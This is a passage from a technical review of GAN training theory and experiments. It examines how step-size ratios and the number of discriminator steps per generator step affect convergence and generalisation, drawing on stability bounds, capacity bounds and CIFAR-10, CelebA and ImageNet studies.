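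Stopping early isn't always necessary. Zhu and colleagues show that if the objective satisfies the PL condition in w and is strongly concave in θ for every sample, replacing one sample moves the trained generator by at most a term of order 1/n plus a multiple of the square root of the training error. Under these conditions, training to convergence tightens this bound, so reaching the training minimum quickly with GDmax does no harm. The case for stopping early thus depends on the discriminator having so little curvature that it can fit sampling noise almost freely.

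## Whether the same step sizes can give both convergence and generalisation

The stability bounds that favour simultaneous updates also favour a slow discriminator, while the convergence theorems require a fast one. None of the papers behind these results combines them to determine whether one step-size ratio τ can give both convergence and generalisation, so the comparison below is an inference from their theorems.

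### The ratios that both sets of theorems allow

For a nonconvex generator and a strongly concave discriminator, Farnia and Ozdaglar's stability bound over long runs is better for GDA than for GDmax when the step-size ratio τ is below κ²/4. Their theorem does not cover ratios above κ². Lin and colleagues guarantee convergence from any starting point with τ = 16(κ + 1)², which always exceeds κ², so the convergence guarantee and the stability bound never apply to the same run.

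Li and colleagues prove that a step-size ratio of only 2κ is enough for GDA to converge near a suitable solution. When κ is above 8, ratios from 2κ to κ²/4 therefore give GDA both local convergence and the better stability bound.

With κ = 100, the window runs from 200 to 2,500, but the global theorem sets τ at 163,216. The table gives the stability bounds, omitting constants, for generator steps of c/t with cℓ = 0.1, after T = 10,000 iterations on n = 50,000 samples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

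| Update rule | Growth with T | Value divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| GDA, τ = 100 | T^0.52 | 0.0025 |
| GDA, τ = 200 | T^0.60 | 0.0051 |
| GDmax | T^0.84 | 0.044 |
| GDA, τ = 10,000 | T^0.91 | 0.087 |

The bound is lowest at a step-size ratio τ of 100, but this ratio equals κ, and GDA can then fail to converge in the worst case. Raising τ to 200 ensures local convergence and only doubles the bound.

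### Why the window proves little

All the values in the table are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The GDmax value is also much too high. As the section on stability explained, two runs of gradient descent on Φ with small steps separate at a rate that doesn't depend on κ. With cℓ = 0.1, this reduces the factor T^0.84, about 2,200, to T^0.09, which is 2.3. A discriminator shared by all the samples can multiply the GDmax bound by a factor of order κ, but that factor doesn't grow with T. With the correction, no value of τ gives GDA the better power of T, so the upper edge of the window comes from the loose GDmax bound.

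The two sets of theorems also assume different step sizes. As the previous section noted, the c/t schedule behind the stability bound can slow the generator. Suppose ℓ = 1 and Φ must fall by 1 along a slope of 0.1. A generator step of size η lowers Φ by about 0.01η, so the step sizes must add up to 100. With steps of 0.1/t, that would take about e^1000 iterations.

Constant step sizes have the opposite problem. With Lin and colleagues' step sizes and κ = 100, the distance between two runs can grow by about 0.25% per iteration in the stability argument. After about 4,400 iterations, this growth cancels the factor 1/n and the bound becomes useless. But the convergence theorem requires about 41 million iterations for ε = 0.1, with ℓ = 1 and Φ starting 1 above its minimum.

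The lower limit of the window is also uncertain, because the local theorem doesn't show that training gets close enough to a solution for a ratio of 2κ to work.

### A game in which both aims favour the same ratio

The quadratic game from the section on convergence shows that the two aims need not conflict. Let each sample z add a term zθ to it:

f(w, θ; z) = −(a/2)w² + bwθ − (μ/2)θ² + zθ, with a = b = 0.5 and μ = 0.05.

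Suppose two full-batch GDA runs use training sets that differ in one sample, so their training averages of z differ slightly. Each iteration multiplies the difference between the runs by the same 2 × 2 matrix that was applied to (w, θ) before, and adds a small constant. With a generator step size of 0.05, the difference therefore grows by about 1.1% per iteration at τ = 1, without limit. At τ = 20 it converges, and the two generators end up 2.2 times as far apart as the two training averages. GDmax ends at the same distance because it converges to the same solutions.

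Equal step sizes are therefore worse than τ = 20 here for both convergence and stability, although the published bound is better for τ = 1. This game is a counterexample to the claim that lowering τ always makes training more stable, but one game with fixed curvature can't establish a general rule. As in the previous section's early-stopping example, the two update rules generalise equally well once they converge to the same generator.

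### A guarantee that covers both errors

A bound that holds for every generator at once avoids the conflict over step sizes. Siqi Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, start from the inequality

‖∇r(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇r_S(w)‖ + ‖∇r(w) − ∇r_S(w)‖.

The convergence theorems bound the first term on the right, the gradient of the training primal risk. For the second term, Siqi Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of order κ√(p_w/n), up to logarithmic factors, where p_w is the number of generator parameters. They assume that both players' parameters stay in bounded sets and that the objective is strongly concave in θ for every sample.

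The factor κ comes from the discriminator. Sampling noise shifts its best response by about G/(μ√n), where G bounds the gradient for one sample. Since f is ℓ-smooth, this shift changes the generator's gradient by at most κG/√n. The factor √p_w appears because the bound must hold for all generators at once. The proof places a fine grid over the generator's parameters, bounds the error at each grid point and uses smoothness to extend the bound to the points in between.

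This bound holds for any τ, step-size schedule and training length. Lin and colleagues' step sizes therefore give both convergence and generalisation for strongly concave discriminators, even though the stability theorem does not cover them. They reduce the expected gradient of the population primal risk to order ε, using on the order of κ²/ε² iterations and p_wκ²/ε² samples. GDmax needs the same number of samples.

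With κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, that number is a million samples per generator parameter, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result therefore settles the question only for small generators.

Siqi Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for GDA that doesn't depend on p_w. They use the same c/t step sizes and Farnia and Ozdaglar's stability analysis, but let all the samples share one discriminator. The bound is of order

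κ^(1+ζ) (T^(1−ζ)/n + 1/√n),

where 1 − ζ is the exponent of T in the table above. For κ = 100, with T, n and cℓ as before, this is about 6 at τ = 100 and about 14 just below τ = 10,000. The first table had a 35-fold difference between these ratios, and here it is only about twofold, because κ^(1+ζ) is larger for the smaller τ and the term 1/√n is the same for both. If the gradients themselves are of order 1, neither value is informative.

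Another bound covers any algorithm whose output depends only on the samples it has drawn, whatever its step sizes. Two runs on datasets that differ in one sample stay identical until that sample is drawn, so the error is at most of order κ(√(T/n) + 1/√n) after T draws. The bound is smaller for shorter runs and depends on the update rule only through the number of draws. A rule that takes k discriminator steps per generator step, with a new sample for each, makes about k times as many draws per generator step, so its bound rises faster as the generator trains.

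The guarantees are weaker without strong concavity. Siqi Zhang and colleagues add a penalty of order 1/√n to the discriminator's objective, where n is the number of samples, apply the strongly concave result, and then account for the change the penalty makes. The bound for the gradient of the Moreau envelope over all generators becomes (p_w/n)^(1/4). Their bound for GDA contains a term n^(−1/8), which is still 0.26 with 50,000 samples.

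#### Results from 2026

The more recent *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* combines stability and convergence analyses in other settings, namely GDA with clipped gradients and GDA that estimates gradients from function values alone. It obtains an excess risk of order 1/√n, which is optimal. With suitable clipping or smoothing parameters, both methods are as stable as ordinary stochastic GDA. The paper also replaces the usual assumption of bounded gradients with a bound on their average squared size, which suits noisy training better.

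*Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* extends its stability guarantees for convex-concave problems to nonsmooth objectives. It analyses an average of the iterates weighted by step size. This averaging makes sense in convex problems, but averaging the parameters of two good neural-network generators may produce a poor generator.

### Discriminator capacity as a rival explanation

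If a discriminator is too simple to fit patterns peculiar to its training set, training it to its optimum can't cause much overfitting. The choice of which discriminators to allow would then matter more for generalisation than the number of training steps.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, give a bound of this kind. Let p_θ be the number of discriminator parameters and let Δ limit the size of the terms in the loss. The distance that the discriminator measures between two samples is within ε of its value on the full distributions when n is at least of order

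p_θ Δ² log(p_θ/ε)/ε²,

where the logarithm also contains Lipschitz constants. A discriminator with few parameters can behave in only a limited number of clearly different ways, so with enough samples every one of its averages is accurate at once. The theorem doesn't assume concavity, so it covers neural networks. It does require a bounded loss, which rules out the plain logarithm of the original GAN but allows a version that keeps the logarithm's argument away from zero.

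The guarantee can also hold at every iteration of a training run, even if the number of iterations is almost exponential in p_θ or in the dimension of the data, whichever is smaller. The length of training therefore hardly matters, whereas in the stability bounds the error grows with T.

Because of the factor Δ², counting the discriminator's parameters isn't enough to tell whether more data will reduce the error. In an example from Ozdaglar and colleagues, the discriminator has only one parameter, but that parameter may be as large as order n, so one sample can change the objective by order √n. Δ² then grows as fast as n, and the trained generator's error doesn't shrink with extra data.

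#### Why the update rule can matter only for large discriminators

Pengchuan Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, bound the population primal gap directly. Their main argument concerns losses of the Wasserstein type. Let dist(P, Q) be the largest difference in average score that any permitted discriminator can produce between distributions P and Q. If P is the true distribution, P_S the training sample and Q_w the generator's output, then r(w) = dist(P, Q_w) and r_S(w) = dist(P_S, Q_w). By the triangle inequality, for every generator,

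|r(w) − r_S(w)| ≤ dist(P, P_S).

The trained generator's population primal gap is therefore at most its empirical primal gap plus 2 dist(P, P_S). The second term depends on how well the permitted discriminators can tell the training set from the true distribution, not on the generator network or the update rule. Pengchuan Zhang and colleagues bound it using the discriminators' ability to fit random labels. They prove nearly the same bound for losses like that of the original GAN.

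If two update rules reach the same training risk, their population risks can differ by at most 2 dist(P, P_S). When this distance is small, GDmax can't generalise much worse than GDA, and the better method is the one that lowers the training risk further. When the distance is large, the bound permits a large difference in generalisation between the update rules but doesn't show that there is one.

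Judging by these theorems, real GANs are in the second situation. With 50,000 samples and ε = 0.1, Arora and colleagues' condition allows about 500 discriminator parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A tighter bound exists for discriminators with spectral normalisation. According to *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), that bound, proved in 2018, depends polynomially on the discriminator's size.

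Capacity can't explain the larger generalisation gap that Farnia and Ozdaglar found with 100 discriminator steps, because both of their runs used the same discriminator network and data, with spectral normalisation. The set of discriminators that training visits, which Ozdaglar and colleagues use to compare GDA with GDmax, may link the two explanations. A short run with small steps may use only part of a large network's capacity.

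#### What a small discriminator misses

Restricting the discriminator makes r and r_S agree, but it also makes them less informative. Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem applies even when the generator only reproduces its training set. If n is large enough for the bound to hold, a discriminator with p_θ parameters can't distinguish those copies from the true distribution. On the figures above, a discriminator with 500 parameters would fail to detect a generator that merely repeated 50,000 training images. Training the discriminator on more real images wouldn't help, because the limit is its capacity.

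Pengchuan Zhang and colleagues quantify the trade-off for a discriminator with a single ReLU neuron. In principle, it can detect any difference between two distributions on a bounded region, because if every neuron has the same average on both, so does every weighted sum of neurons, and these sums can approximate any continuous function. It also generalises well. With 50,000 samples and data scaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin, the population primal gap is at most 0.056 plus the training error, with 95% probability.

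But a small one-neuron distance guarantees little about stronger measures. Pengchuan Zhang and colleagues consider the bounded Lipschitz distance, which allows every function whose values and slope are at most 1 in size. They bound it by the one-neuron distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3), where d is the dimension of the data. For a 64 × 64 colour image, d is 12,288, so a one-neuron distance of 0.056 gives a bound of 0.9995.

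*Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* also describes examples in which a neural-network discriminator provably approximates the Wasserstein distance, if some generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. A discriminator suited to its generator can then avoid much of the trade-off.

### How regularisation narrows the difference between GDA and GDmax

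Subtracting a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² from a concave objective keeps the discriminator's parameters small, which limits its effective capacity. The penalty also adds curvature, which lowers κ. The table compares κ = 100 with κ = 10 at the same ℓ, keeping T = 10,000 and cℓ = 0.1.

| Quantity | κ = 100 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Window for τ | 200 to 2,500 | 20 to 25 |
| τ in the global convergence theorem | 163,216 | 1,936 |
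| Power of T for GDA at τ = 2κ | 256 | 26 |
| Power of T for GDmax, as published | 2,209 | 32 |
| Ascent steps per generator step that keep GDmax accurate | about 200 | about 20 |
| Samples per generator parameter for ε = 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The published GDmax value is almost nine times the GDA value at κ = 100, but only about 1.2 times at κ = 10. The window between the two values has nearly closed by then, but it matters little whether the step size falls inside it. A better-conditioned discriminator stays close to its best response even with single steps, so GDA and GDmax give the generator similar gradients. The inner loop also needs less computation.

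Other forms of regularisation may not have this effect on κ. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation limit the discriminator's size or slope, which improves the capacity bounds, but they don't guarantee any curvature in θ. Farnia and Ozdaglar used spectral normalisation partly to help the discriminator get close to its optimum within a limited number of steps, but their theorems don't show that it does.

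A stronger penalty can also lower the measured generalisation error without improving the generator. Suppose the training data in the penalised Dirac-GAN average 0.05, while the true mean is 0. The training primal risk near its minimum is (w − 0.05)²/(2μ), so training puts the generator at w = 0.05 whatever the penalty. The population primal risk there is 0.0125 when μ = 0.1 and 0.00125 when μ = 1, a tenfold fall for the same generator. Testing whether regularisation or a different update rule has improved a generator therefore requires a measure that doesn't change with the discriminator.

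## What GAN experiments show about the number of discriminator steps

Most of the theorems assume a discriminator far simpler than those used in practice, so only experiments can show how much the number of discriminator steps matters in a real GAN. Published GANs use between one and a hundred discriminator steps per generator step. Few papers vary that number while keeping everything else fixed, and fewer still measure the result on images outside the training set.

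### One step against a hundred

In the most direct test, Farnia and Ozdaglar trained GANs with the original GAN loss, four-layer convolutional networks and a spectrally normalised discriminator. They used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and 160,000 CelebA faces for training and 40,000 for testing. In the single-step runs, each network took one Adam step per iteration at a learning rate of 0.0001. In the runs that imitate GDmax, the discriminator took 100 Adam steps per generator step at a learning rate of 0.0005. All runs lasted 100,000 iterations.

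With one discriminator step per generator update, the training and test risks stayed close together. With 100 steps, there was a considerable gap between them after 30,000 iterations on both data sets, and it grew until about iteration 60,000. The test risk then fluctuated, possibly because even 100 steps no longer kept the discriminator near its optimum.

The images differed less than the risks did. On CIFAR-10 the single-step samples looked sharper, although the 100-step run had no serious training failure. On CelebA both sets of samples looked about equally good. These comparisons were made by eye, without a Fréchet inception distance (FID) or similar score to support them.

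#### What the gap measures

In the theory, the primal risk uses the best discriminator for the training set in one case and the best for the true distribution in the other. Farnia and Ozdaglar don't describe training a second discriminator for the test images, so their estimates probably use the one from training for both. If so, the generated images contribute the same amount to both risks, apart from sampling noise, and the gap reduces to

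(average of log D(x) over test images) − (average of log D(x) over training images).

This quantity is a poor measure of the generator's quality. A discriminator that has memorised its training images might score them 0.9 and test images 0.5. The gap would then be −0.59, whatever the quality of the generated images.

A generator that copies training images could shift the gap in the opposite direction, because the discriminator would struggle to tell training images from generated ones. Farnia and Ozdaglar report this kind of difficulty in their CelebA experiment and call it a sign of potential overfitting. A single discriminator's scores can't separate the two effects, because both networks influence those scores.

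The sample size is a smaller concern. Each estimate uses 2,000 images, which keeps ordinary sampling noise low. But log D has no lower limit, so a few test images scored close to zero can dominate the average. If the discriminator scores 5% of the test images at 0.00005, those images alone lower the test risk by about 0.5.

#### How much more the discriminator trained

The two kinds of run differ in more than the number of discriminator steps. The size of Adam's steps is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a discriminator that takes 100 steps at five times the rate can move up to about 500 times as far between generator updates as one that takes a single step. It also processes each training image far more often.

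The table shows how often, calculated from the batch size of 100. For comparison, it also includes R3GAN, the image model that Huang and colleagues built on their two gradient penalties. R3GAN uses the StyleGAN3 code base, which takes one step on each network per batch.

| CIFAR-10 run | Discriminator steps per generator step | Times the discriminator sees each training image |
|---|---|---|
| Farnia and Ozdaglar, complete run | 1 | 200 |
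| Farnia and Ozdaglar, at 30,000 iterations | 100 | 6,000 |
| Farnia and Ozdaglar, complete run | 100 | 20,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, complete run | 1 | 5,000 |

By iteration 30,000, the discriminator in the 100-step run had trained on each image 30 times as often as the single-step discriminator did in its whole run. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gap comes from taking many steps between generator updates or from training the discriminator for a long time. A single-step run of 3 million iterations would have trained the discriminator on each image just as often, and might also have produced a gap.

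### Step counts in earlier GANs

The original GAN used one discriminator step per generator step to save computation, and the Wasserstein GAN used five to keep its critic close to the optimum. The version with a gradient penalty also used five, but Heusel and colleagues matched or beat its results with one larger critic step, so the need for five steps was at least partly due to the step size.

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) tried to get the benefit of extra discriminator steps without permanently applying them. Their method computes the discriminator that K further ascent steps would produce and uses it in the generator's loss. The generator's gradient includes the effect of w on those K steps. The actual discriminator then takes only one step. As K grows, the generator's loss approaches Φ(w), provided the ascent steps reach the best response.

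"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" tested generator updates that account for the discriminator's next several steps, which is called unrolling. The training images each combined three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations, and the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size. The ordinary GAN produced about 31 combinations, while unrolling ten steps raised this to about 327. This is good evidence that a generator is less prone to mode collapse when it anticipates the discriminator's response. But unrolling also made each generator step take much more computation, and counting combinations doesn't test whether the generator overfits.

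Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) tried between one and six discriminator steps for BigGAN, a large model trained on ImageNet, and used two because it gave the best results. Their search doesn't support either single steps or best-response training as a general rule.

### Discriminators that memorise

BigGAN also shows that a discriminator can memorise its training set with far fewer than 100 steps per generator step. Brock and colleagues' discriminator recognised more than 98% of ImageNet training images as real, but its accuracy on validation images was 50% to 55%, about the same as guessing. Like Farnia and Ozdaglar's discriminators, it used spectral normalisation.

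The generator nevertheless produced the best ImageNet samples of its time, and Brock and colleagues found no sign that it was copying training images. They argued that a discriminator doesn't have to generalise, as long as it gives the generator a useful signal. A gap between a discriminator's training and test scores is therefore weak evidence of a bad generator.

Memorisation can still destabilise training. In Huang and colleagues' stacked-digit experiments, when runs with only the R1 penalty diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. They cite earlier studies that attribute this to memorised real samples, because a discriminator can keep the R1 penalty low at those samples and still have steep gradients elsewhere.

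Even with single discriminator steps and two gradient penalties, R3GAN needed data augmentation to limit discriminator overfitting on larger image sets. Huang and colleagues randomly crop, recolour and otherwise alter the images before passing them to the discriminator. The probability of these alterations starts at zero and rises to between 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the data set, because the discriminator starts to overfit only later in training. They also found that adding capacity to the low-resolution layers sped up overfitting and generally didn't improve FID.

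Small data sets make the problem worse. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) reports that the discriminator tends to memorise the training images within the first 20% of training. R3GAN's original schedule for 256 × 256 faces cuts the weight of the gradient penalties from 150 to 15 early in training. On small medical data sets, this cut lets the discriminator overwhelm the generator, causing FID to oscillate and then worsen again late in training. The paper proposes starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it, without changing the number of discriminator steps.

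### A controlled comparison on CIFAR-10

In *Deciding When to Switch* (August 2026), Kim, Wu and colleagues compared update schedules under much more controlled conditions than Farnia and Ozdaglar had. Every run used the same residual networks, with spectral normalisation in the discriminator, and lasted for 100,000 generator updates. They repeated each setting with five random seeds. The fixed schedules used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both networks, while the two-timescale runs used 0.0004 for the discriminator and 0.0001 for the generator. The adaptive schedule, explained below, alternates between the networks and varies the number of updates per turn from one to ten.

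The table gives the mean and standard deviation, across seeds, of each run's best FID. The hinge loss is an alternative that gives the discriminator no further reward for a sample once the discriminator separates it by a set margin.

| Schedule | FID, original loss | FID, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator step | 83.4 ± 6.4 | 80.3 ± 8.5 |
| Two-timescale, τ = 4 | 35.0 ± 6.0 | 31.1 ± 5.6 |
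| Five discriminator steps | 17.5 ± 0.6 | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Adaptive | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 13.2 ± 0.4 |

This is the strongest evidence here in favour of several discriminator steps. Increasing the number of steps from one to five lowered FID by more than 65 points with each loss. Each score is its run's best at any checkpoint, so a collapse late in training can't explain the difference.

Some of the five-step runs' advantage may still come from extra computation. They made 600,000 network updates, while the single-step runs made only 200,000. A single-step run with the same number of updates would have updated the generator three times as often. The learning rates fell to zero by the 100,000th generator update, so the single-step runs couldn't have caught up just by continuing.

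In Kim and colleagues' experiment, raising the discriminator's learning rate gave only part of the benefit of taking five discriminator steps. This seems to conflict with Heusel and colleagues' result for the Wasserstein GAN, but the two experiments used different losses and regularisation. Kim and colleagues also tried only one pair of unequal learning rates. The generator's rate in that pair was half its rate in the other runs, so the generator could move less in the same number of updates.

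The comparison also does not show that single steps always fail. Farnia and Ozdaglar got reasonable images from a smaller spectrally normalised GAN trained on the same data with single steps, and R3GAN reached an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10, although it also received the class labels. The best number of steps evidently depends on the architecture, the regularisation and the learning rates.

Kim and colleagues calculated FID against the training images and did not use the test set. Their results show which schedule fits the training distribution better, so they can't be used to test the claim that extra discriminator steps worsen generalisation.

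### Choosing the number of steps during training

The adaptive schedule in Kim and colleagues' comparison replaces the fixed number of steps with a statistical test. The discriminator trains until there is enough evidence that it can separate real from generated images. The discriminator is then frozen, and the generator trains until the discriminator can no longer separate them well enough.

Suppose that D gives a score between 0 and 1. The test for the discriminator starts from the hypothesis that its average score on real images exceeds its average on generated ones by at most a. After every update, the algorithm draws a new batch of pairs, each with a real image x and a generated image y, and calculates for each pair

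e = 4D(x)(1 − D(y)) / (1 + a)².

If the hypothesis is true, e is at most 1 on average, so large values of e are evidence against it. Let u be the average of D(x) and v the average of 1 − D(y). The bound on the average of e holds because u + v is at most 1 + a and 4uv can't exceed (u + v)².

With a = 0.1, a discriminator that scores every real image at 0.55 and every generated image at 0.45 gives e = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, e is 1.19 for every pair, and the evidence grows quickly.

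The algorithm averages each e with 1, to limit the effect of a single low value, and multiplies the results over the batch. It combines the batches into a running product in a similar way. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that this product ever exceeds 10 is at most 10%, no matter how often it is checked. Once the product passes 10, the discriminator stops training and the generator starts. The generator's phase uses the reverse test, which measures the evidence that the frozen discriminator's average scores now differ by less than 0.3. Each phase ends after at most ten updates, even if the evidence is still too weak.

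#### What the adaptive schedule gained

Under the original loss, the adaptive schedule improved on five fixed steps by 1.7 FID points, well beyond the variation between seeds. All four settings that Kim and colleagues tried scored between 15.6 and 16.0, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular setting. Under the hinge loss, the gain was only 0.3, about one standard deviation. Kim and colleagues also chose the final settings using the same five seeds and scores that they report, which slightly favours the adaptive method.

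The reported results do not include the number of discriminator updates that the adaptive runs used on CIFAR-10. In a smaller experiment on synthetic data, the later discriminator phases typically reached the limit of ten updates, while the generator often took only one. If the same happened on CIFAR-10, the adaptive runs did up to twice as much discriminator training as the five-step runs, and a fixed schedule of ten steps would be a fairer comparison.

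Kim and colleagues trained GANs on 5,000 synthetic points from 16 clusters, and the best fixed schedule depended on the loss. Five discriminator steps followed by one generator step did not recover the clusters under any of the three losses tested. Five steps on each network worked for the original loss and fairly well for the hinge loss, but only partly for a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. However, each run lasted 6,000 rounds, so taking five generator steps per round gave the generator 30,000 updates instead of 6,000. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the ratio of discriminator to generator steps.

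The test also can't detect memorisation, because its new batches come from the training set. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee is conditional on that set. A discriminator that has memorised the training images easily separates them from generated ones, so its phase ends early. This limits further discriminator training, but the test gives the same result for a discriminator that has learned a real difference. Running the test on held-out images would distinguish the two.

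#### Other adaptive rules

Other methods adapt training without a formal test. Kim and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Ouyang, Chen and Agam, designed for the Wasserstein GAN, that chooses which network to update by comparing how fast the two losses are changing. *Fast-Slow Co-advancing Optimizer* (2025) keeps the number of updates fixed and uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adapt the discriminator's step size, making it very small when the discriminator learns so quickly that the generator stops improving. The two-timescale rule does the reverse, keeping the discriminator faster throughout.

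### Recent practice

Recent GANs still use different numbers of discriminator steps, and most papers copy the number from an earlier model. R3GAN takes one discriminator step per generator step and has no published ablation of that choice. It reached an FID of 2.75 on 256 × 256 faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, and Huang and colleagues credit the improvement to the loss and the architecture. They also report recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones in a feature space. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN's recall was 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the much larger StyleGAN-XL. High recall shows that a generator covers the real images, but a generator that copied its training set would also have high recall if it were measured on that set.

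*EmbeddGAN* (2026) introduces a GAN that also works best with one embedding step per generator step. It replaces the discriminator's real-or-fake score with a network that embeds images as vectors and a measure of statistical dependence called Gini distance correlation. On CelebA, FID worsened steadily as the number of embedding steps increased. With one step the generator produced varied, recognisable faces, but with ten it produced mostly noise and blurred faces. The paper's explanation is that the embedding network gets too far ahead of the generator for its signal to remain useful.

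Every run in that comparison stops at epoch 300. If each embedding step uses a new batch of training images, the generator had a tenth as many updates in the ten-step run as in the single-step run. Undertraining could then explain some of the damage, and the result would not contradict the CIFAR-10 comparison above, in which every generator had the same number of updates.

#### Five critic steps with a different loss

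BOLT-GAN keeps the five critic steps of the Wasserstein GAN. In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) start from the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in telling real images from generated ones. The critic minimises an upper bound on this rate, and the generator is trained to raise it. In practice, the loss is the difference between the critic's average scores on real and generated images, after a sigmoid maps each score to between 0 and 1.

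Experiments compared BOLT-GAN with a Wasserstein GAN that had the same networks, gradient penalty and five critic steps. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, BOLT-GAN had an FID of 44.2 and the Wasserstein GAN 60.0. On bedroom photographs, the scores were 28.4 and 102.5. The experiments did not vary the number of critic steps, so they don't show that five is the best number for this loss.

The CIFAR-10 experiments varied the regularisation but kept the loss and other settings the same, which helps isolate the effect of regularisation. The scores below are averages over three seeds after 30 epochs.

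| Regularisation of the critic | FID |
|---|---|
| None | about 380 |
| Weight clipping | 96.4 |
| Spectral normalisation | 51.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 43.7 |

Without regularisation, the best critic for this loss jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives the generator little or no gradient, as Arjovsky and Bottou found for the original loss. The same five steps produced results ranging from failure to reasonable images, depending on how the critic was regularised. If an experiment changes both the regularisation and the number of steps, researchers could easily attribute this difference to the wrong cause. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues calculated FID from stored statistics of real images and did not report a separate held-out score.

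#### Distilling diffusion models

Researchers also use similar two-network training to speed up diffusion models, which normally need many network evaluations per image. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) introduced DMD2, which trains a generator to match a diffusion model's output in one or a few evaluations. A second diffusion model, the critic, learns the distribution of the generator's current images. The generator's gradient comes from the difference between the original diffusion model's predictions and the critic's.

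That gradient is accurate only while the critic tracks the generator's changes, which is also the argument for best-response updates. Yin and colleagues found that five critic updates per generator update balanced stability and speed well. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, using five updates lowered FID from 3.48 to 2.61, and adding a GAN loss lowered it to 1.51.

DMD2's critic is less likely to memorise its training images than an ordinary discriminator. It learns its main task from generated images, and the generator can always supply new ones. It classifies real images from a finite set only for the added GAN loss. DMD2's success with five updates is therefore good evidence that an accurate critic helps the generator, but it doesn't show much about what happens when a discriminator trains repeatedly on the same real images.

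### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

None of these experiments compares different numbers of discriminator steps at equal computation and then measures the generators on held-out data. A decisive experiment would first fix the total number of gradient evaluations. With 600,000 network updates, a run with one discriminator step per generator update makes 300,000 generator updates, a five-step run makes 100,000 and a 100-step run makes about 5,900. Measuring computing time would be a useful second check, because each generator update also backpropagates through the discriminator. Recording results throughout training would also allow comparisons at equal numbers of generator updates and equal numbers of passes through the training images.

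A fair comparison would use the same networks, loss, data augmentation and discriminator regularisation in every run, but tune the learning rates separately for each schedule, because the best rate probably changes with the number of steps. Each schedule would get the same number of tuning runs, and its rates would be chosen on validation images excluded from the final measurement. The comparison would also need several seeds, since the standard deviations in Kim and colleagues' single-step runs exceeded 6 FID points.

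For the final measurement, one would freeze each trained generator and train a discriminator from scratch to distinguish its output from half of the held-out images, then score that discriminator on the other half. The expected score is a lower bound on the generator's population primal risk, the score of the best possible discriminator. Repeating the measurement with several discriminator architectures would reduce the chance of missing a flaw that one architecture can't detect.

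CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would leave only 5,000 for training the new discriminator, which could then overfit and underestimate a generator's flaws. A larger data set such as CelebA would be more suitable.

Two further measurements would show which network had overfitted. Comparing the original discriminator's scores on training and held-out images would show whether it had memorised its training set. Comparing FID against equal numbers of training and held-out images would help to show whether the generator had moved closer to the training images than to the rest of the distribution. If the discriminator's scores differed between the two sets but FID did not, a gap like the one in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment would not mean that the extra steps had produced a worse generator.
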